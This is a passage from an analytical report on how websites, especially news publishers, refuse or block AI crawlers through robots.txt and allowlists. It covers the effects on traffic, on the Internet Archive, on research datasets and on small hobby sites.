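Zyte's headline figure of four in ten needs more caution. It combines the 12.7% of sites that name an AI crawler with the 27.2% that refuse all crawlers with one general rule. Zyte acknowledges that some of those general rules may be much older than AI crawlers. Such a rule also applies to Googlebot unless the owner makes an exception, and few popular sites can do without Google. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4.0% of sites refused Googlebot, and every publisher in the FT Strategies sample left at least part of its site open to it. Few sites seem to refuse everyone except a few search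 engines, since only about 2% of publishers do. Zyte therefore probably counted some rules that other researchers would not, and 12.7% is a better estimate of how many popular sites deliberately refuse AI.

A site's subject affects whether it refuses AI crawlers at least as much as its popularity does. Zyte found that 64% of newspaper sites refused at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 2 to 3% of transport, logistics and utilities sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that 4.0% of shopping sites refused GPTBot. A newspaper's product is its text, while a shop or haulage company would probably be glad for a chatbot to repeat everything on its site.

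Many owners also restrict search crawlers less than training crawlers, because they still hope that AI search will send them readers. Of the 70 large publishers, 39 completely refused GPTBot, but only 16 completely refused OAI-SearchBot, which supplies ChatGPT's search results. In Zyte's sample, five sites refused GPTBot for each one that explicitly allowed it, while the ratio for OAI-SearchBot was two to one.

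### Publishers that refuse everyone by default

In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, stopped listing the bots it refused and began listing those it accepted. A minimal robots.txt allowlist looks like this:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The site owner here allows Google's crawler and one of the Internet Archive's, and asks all others to stay away. The Wall Street Journal's allowlist has more than 60 bots, according to Deck. It includes search engines' crawlers and three bots from OpenAI, which licenses content from News Corp, the parent company of the Journal's publisher, Dow Jones. Reuters and Time have also adopted allowlists. The Atlantic allows only bots that belong to its licensing partners or send it many visitors.

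With an allowlist, a site owner doesn't have to keep up with new bots. Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, while the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied mentioned an average of 15.5. The magazine publisher People Inc. goes further by actively blocking unlisted bots. When it switched to this approach in early 2026, the number of different bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

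Two percent of 1,000 publishers is about 20 sites, many of them owned by News Corp, so the figure reflects the decisions of very few owners. Dow Jones says it uses its list to tell AI companies that they must negotiate for access. The walking club could copy the same lines into its own file, which might reduce the load on its server, but AI companies are unlikely to negotiate with it.

A robots.txt file also doesn't show which companies have a deal with the site. FT Strategies found that the Spanish newspaper El País refused Perplexity's crawler even though the newspaper's owner has a partnership with Perplexity. A licensed company can receive articles through a private feed, so it may not need to crawl the site.

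### What refusing AI crawlers does to traffic

Large publishers may lose readers when they block AI crawlers, but the estimated loss has shrunk. In December 2025, *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) put it at 23%. By April 2026, Zhao and Berman had renamed the paper *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* and lowered their estimate to a loss of about 7% of weekly visits within six weeks.

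Both versions centre on 30 large news sites, including CNN and The New York Times, and compare sites that began refusing GPTBot in different months. Suppose one site starts refusing it in September and its visits fall from 100 million a month to 90 million. Over the same period, visits fall from 100 million to 97 million at another site, which starts refusing GPTBot only later. The second site's decline is roughly what would have happened to the first anyway, so the estimated effect of refusing GPTBot is 90/97 − 1, or about −7%.

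| Version | Traffic data | News sites | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Worldwide visits, possibly including bots | 30 large sites | −23% |
| December 2025 | Desktop browsing by American households | 30 large sites | −14% |
| December 2025 | The same households | More than 10 recorded visits a day | −9% |
| December 2025 | The same households | 1 to 10 recorded visits a day | +60% |
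| December 2025 | The same households | Less than 1 recorded visit a day | +26%, not statistically significant |
| April 2026 | Weekly visits | 30 large sites | About −7% |

In the April version, the loss is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers show no clear effect. The 60% gain for medium-sized sites in the earlier version was therefore probably due to chance, as it was based on sites for which the household panel recorded only a few visits a day.

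Traffic at the 30 sites showed no unusual trend before they refused GPTBot, and the researchers found no simultaneous changes to the rules for search engines' crawlers, so neither explains the lost visits. But publishers chose when to act, and something else they did in the same month, such as tightening a paywall, could also have reduced their traffic.

It's also unclear how the refusals could have reduced traffic so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that refusing a crawler makes a publisher less visible in AI answers, so fewer people think of visiting it. Their data for this estimate end before AI Overviews appeared, when far fewer people got their news from AI, so the effect of a refusal today could be larger or smaller. The owner of a small site can't tell from these results whether refusing would lead to a loss or a gain.

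### Blocking the archive to stop AI

News publishers have also begun to refuse crawlers from the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine lets people read old copies of web pages. They fear that AI companies will take their articles from those copies. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that 382 news sites, 342 of them local, refused at least one crawler linked to the Archive in May 2026, up from 241 sites in January. Many of the sites belong to five large American newspaper groups, so here too big companies made most of the decisions, even for small newspapers.

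The real increase may be smaller than those figures. Between the two counts, Deck and Tameez added crawler names to their search and checked additional sites by hand, so they may have found some refusals that already existed in January. They also counted refusals of a crawler name that the Archive says it doesn't use, and refusing only that name doesn't keep the Archive out. The same problem affects a figure in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), which reports that 23 major news sites block "ia_archiverbot", another name the Archive says it doesn't use.

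Counts of robots.txt rules miss publishers that restrict the Archive in other ways. WIRED reports that The Guardian lets the Archive's crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. The trend also extends beyond the United States. heise online's *Fighting AI training* mentions refusals by El País and Le Monde in France, though it found no German sites on the list.

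No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive says it watches for scraping and limits how fast anyone can download pages. In *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), Masnick predicts that publishers will come to see blocking the Archive as a huge mistake. Publishers could reply that they can't take articles back once an AI company has copied them, so a block imposed only after they had proof would come too late.

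Other journalists also lose access when newspapers block the Internet Archive. B.J. Mendelson edits The Monroe Gazette, a newsletter that covers parts of New York State with little other local news. Mendelson relies on old articles from newspapers that have since closed and says the work would be "incredibly difficult" without the Archive. In Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), the reporter Karl Bode writes that website owners have deleted the vast majority of his work over several decades. If a newspaper blocks the Archive and later closes, there may be no public copy of its recent articles left.

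The Archive is trying to persuade newsrooms to preserve their own work. It began training 33 newsrooms in December 2025, working with two journalism organisations, and aims to reach 300 by the end of 2027.

### Researchers and new search engines

Academics often study the web through Common Crawl's public copies of it, which AI companies also use for training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the top million sites refused Common Crawl's crawler, nearly as many as refused GPTBot. They also found that more than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text drawn from Common Crawl, came from pages that sites have since closed to the crawler. Anyone who repeats the collection today and respects robots.txt will get a different sample of the web.

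Smaller projects have the same difficulty. Artificial Wasteland's *When the Wall Went Up* describes one that cites 2,870 sources on 859 websites. In September 2026 the project checked whether each site's robots.txt file still allowed it to reread the pages it had cited, and 90 sites did not. To date each refusal, it searched the Wayback Machine for the last copy of the file that allowed access and the first that didn't. It dated about half of the refusals to within four days. This method works only while the Internet Archive can still visit the sites.

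Site owners who block unknown crawlers usually make an exception for Googlebot, which puts new search engines at a disadvantage. Marginalia, a search engine that one programmer built to find small, non-commercial sites, can hardly negotiate with every publisher that has an allowlist. If allowlists spread well beyond 2% of publishers, they would protect Google, on which most sites already depend, from competition.

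### Reliable news closes, misinformation stays open

Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than sites that publish misinformation. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites are also less likely to have the file. Among all working sites, including those without one, the shares were 57.8% and 6.7%.

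The gap between reputable and misinformation sites has widened quickly. The share of the reputable sites that refused an AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites that did so stayed below 10%.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found much the same for GPTBot alone. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% refused it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Both studies used the same organisation's ratings, so they don't independently confirm which sites are reliable. Reputable sites also tend to be more popular, and popular sites refuse crawlers more often. But popularity can't explain most of the difference, because only a quarter of the thousand most popular websites refused GPTBot.

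The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is smaller for active blocking, in which a site rejects a crawler's requests. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the names of AI crawlers and found that 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites blocked those using two names associated with Anthropic. Among the sites that did, nearly half of the reputable ones but under 2% of the misinformation ones also refused those crawlers in robots.txt. Many misinformation sites may therefore be blocking AI crawlers without having decided to, perhaps because their security software does it by default.

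If AI companies obey robots.txt and don't replace the missing articles, their models will learn from a less reliable selection of news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this effect in FineWeb, a large public collection of training text. The share of text from highly factual sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases. Sites' refusals to be crawled may have contributed, but the study doesn't separate them from other changes in FineWeb's contents. However, the share of FineWeb that scored well on an automatic test of educational quality rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

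Large AI companies can buy licences to the best newspapers. University groups and startups that train on free public collections usually can't afford them, so the news missing from those collections probably affects their models more.

### How fast the web loses pages anyway

The studies of robots.txt didn't follow small sites to see whether they shut down. Any attempt to do so has to allow for the fact that web pages were disappearing long before AI crawlers arrived. In *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center reported that 38% of pages that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later. If the loss was steady, the yearly rate was

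1 − 0.62^(1/10) = 4.7%

At that rate, about 17% of the pages online when ChatGPT appeared would have disappeared within four years even without language models. A long list of closed websites is therefore weak evidence about AI unless someone compares it with this normal loss. Pages also disappear when an owner redesigns a site that stays open, so the rate for whole sites is different.

Bot defences have made these losses harder to measure. Researchers usually check old links with a program, and a site that blocks the program may look dead even though people can still open it. Researchers would now need to check at least a sample of the failures by hand in an ordinary browser.

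The number of registered domain names is a poor measure of how many sites have closed. Verisign, the company that runs the .com registry, counted about 350 million domains worldwide at the end of 2022 and about 364 million two years later. This growth doesn't suggest mass closures, but it could hide a large loss of hobby sites. If half of five million hobby sites had given up their domains, other registrations would still have pushed the total up. The count also gives a spammer with eighteen domains more weight than a walking club with one.

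### Shutdowns that owners blame on bots

Jazzband is one of the clearest cases of an organisation that decided to close because of AI spam, but it was a group of programmers, not a site people visited to read.

The sites that crawlers strained, such as Ott's and JS Bin, mostly stayed online. These examples are biased towards survival, though, because the owner of a forum that closed last year, who has probably stopped reading messages about it, is unlikely to answer a survey about bots.

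Owners' explanations also need careful reading, because a site may close for several reasons. Someone who closes a fifteen-year-old forum may mention crawlers, a falling number of posts and a new baby in the same farewell message. The crawlers may have affected only the timing of a closure that would have happened anyway.

A better study would take a random sample of small sites that existed before ChatGPT's release and check each year whether each site still opened for a person, whether it had added a login, and whether its owner had moved elsewhere. If 4.7% of sites normally close each year, a sample of 10,000 would lose about 470. Chance alone would seldom move that number by more than about 40, so a rise to 570 would stand out clearly. To test whether AI was the cause, the researchers could compare dynamic sites such as forums, which crawlers strain most, with static sites that have similar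 readers.

### Moves to Discord, newsletters and logins

When a forum moves to Discord, its new discussions no longer appear in search engines, even if anyone can join for free. Someone with a question about a bicycle gear has to know that the group exists, create an account and search it. The old forum may stay online as a read-only archive, so a study that checked only whether its pages still opened would miss the move.

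Newsletters are harder to classify. Many writers email each issue and also post it on a public page, so a blogger who starts a newsletter may still be publishing on the open web. If only subscribers can read the issues, the writer has left the open web. A newsletter also makes the writer more dependent on Gmail's spam filter, so moving to email doesn't free the writer from the power of large technology companies.

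The number of Discord groups or newsletters wouldn't show how much AI contributed to people moving there. Strickler saw people moving to both in 2019, and both have attractions unrelated to bots. A forum's owner may be tired of maintaining a server, and a newsletter makes it easy to charge readers. To link these moves to AI, researchers would need to ask owners why they left, or check whether moves became more common after attacks by spammers or crawlers.

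Public discussion can also shrink on a forum that neither moves nor restricts access, as it did on Stack Overflow when programmers started asking chatbots instead. A count of closed or relocated forums would miss that decline.

Some owners close only part of a site, for example by blocking access to a wiki's old page versions or by refusing strangers' submissions to a software project. Most surveys would still count these sites as open, although newcomers can do less on them than before.

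### Whether AI could bring amateurs back

Masnick argues on Techdirt that coding agents could let amateurs tinker with websites again, as he did in the 1990s on free web space from GeoCities.

A coding agent that speeds up building a site would lower the cost of starting one more than the cost of keeping it open. Suppose a hobbyist who writes about old bicycles needs 40 hours to build a site by hand and values an hour at $20. That is $800, or about $13 a month over five years. If the agent cuts the work to 8 hours, the cost falls to less than $3 a month, not counting the fee for the agent.

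| Hobby site's net value per month | Built by hand | Built with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| With its original visits | $27 | $37 |
| After visits fall by 30% | $21 | $31 |
| The same, with $50 more for hosting and defence | −$29 | −$19 |

The saving of nearly $11 a month is more than the hobbyist pays for hosting, so it might well persuade someone to start a site. It wouldn't be enough to keep a site open if crawlers added $50 a month to its costs. But an agent could convert a site that builds every page on request into one that sends stored files, which might avoid most of that $50.

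Testing Masnick's argument would require counting new personal sites with human writing before and after coding agents became common. Existing counts of AI text can't test it, because someone who has an agent write a site's code but writes the articles themselves would count as a human author.

Amateurs also need a reason to publish. In a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Dash writes that AI companies can't keep taking from online communities without expecting people to say "enough". A hobbyist who objects to AI training on their work won't publish just because sites are easier to build.

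Cheaper tools don't bring a site readers, but independent directories, in which people list sites they consider worth visiting, can help. An editor who spends five minutes on each site and five hours a week can check about 3,000 a year, which is plenty for a guide to cycling blogs. Spammers gain little by flooding the directory because the editor can ignore anything unfamiliar. This puts new sites at a disadvantage, but a human editor can recognise a good one that no one links to yet.

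Readers can follow a site through its feed, a file that lists the site's newest pages. An app checks the file regularly and shows new posts in order, so the writer doesn't depend on a search engine or social network to reach people who already like the site. But a strict filter may treat the app as a bot, so an owner who turns one on to keep out crawlers can cut off the site's most loyal readers without noticing.
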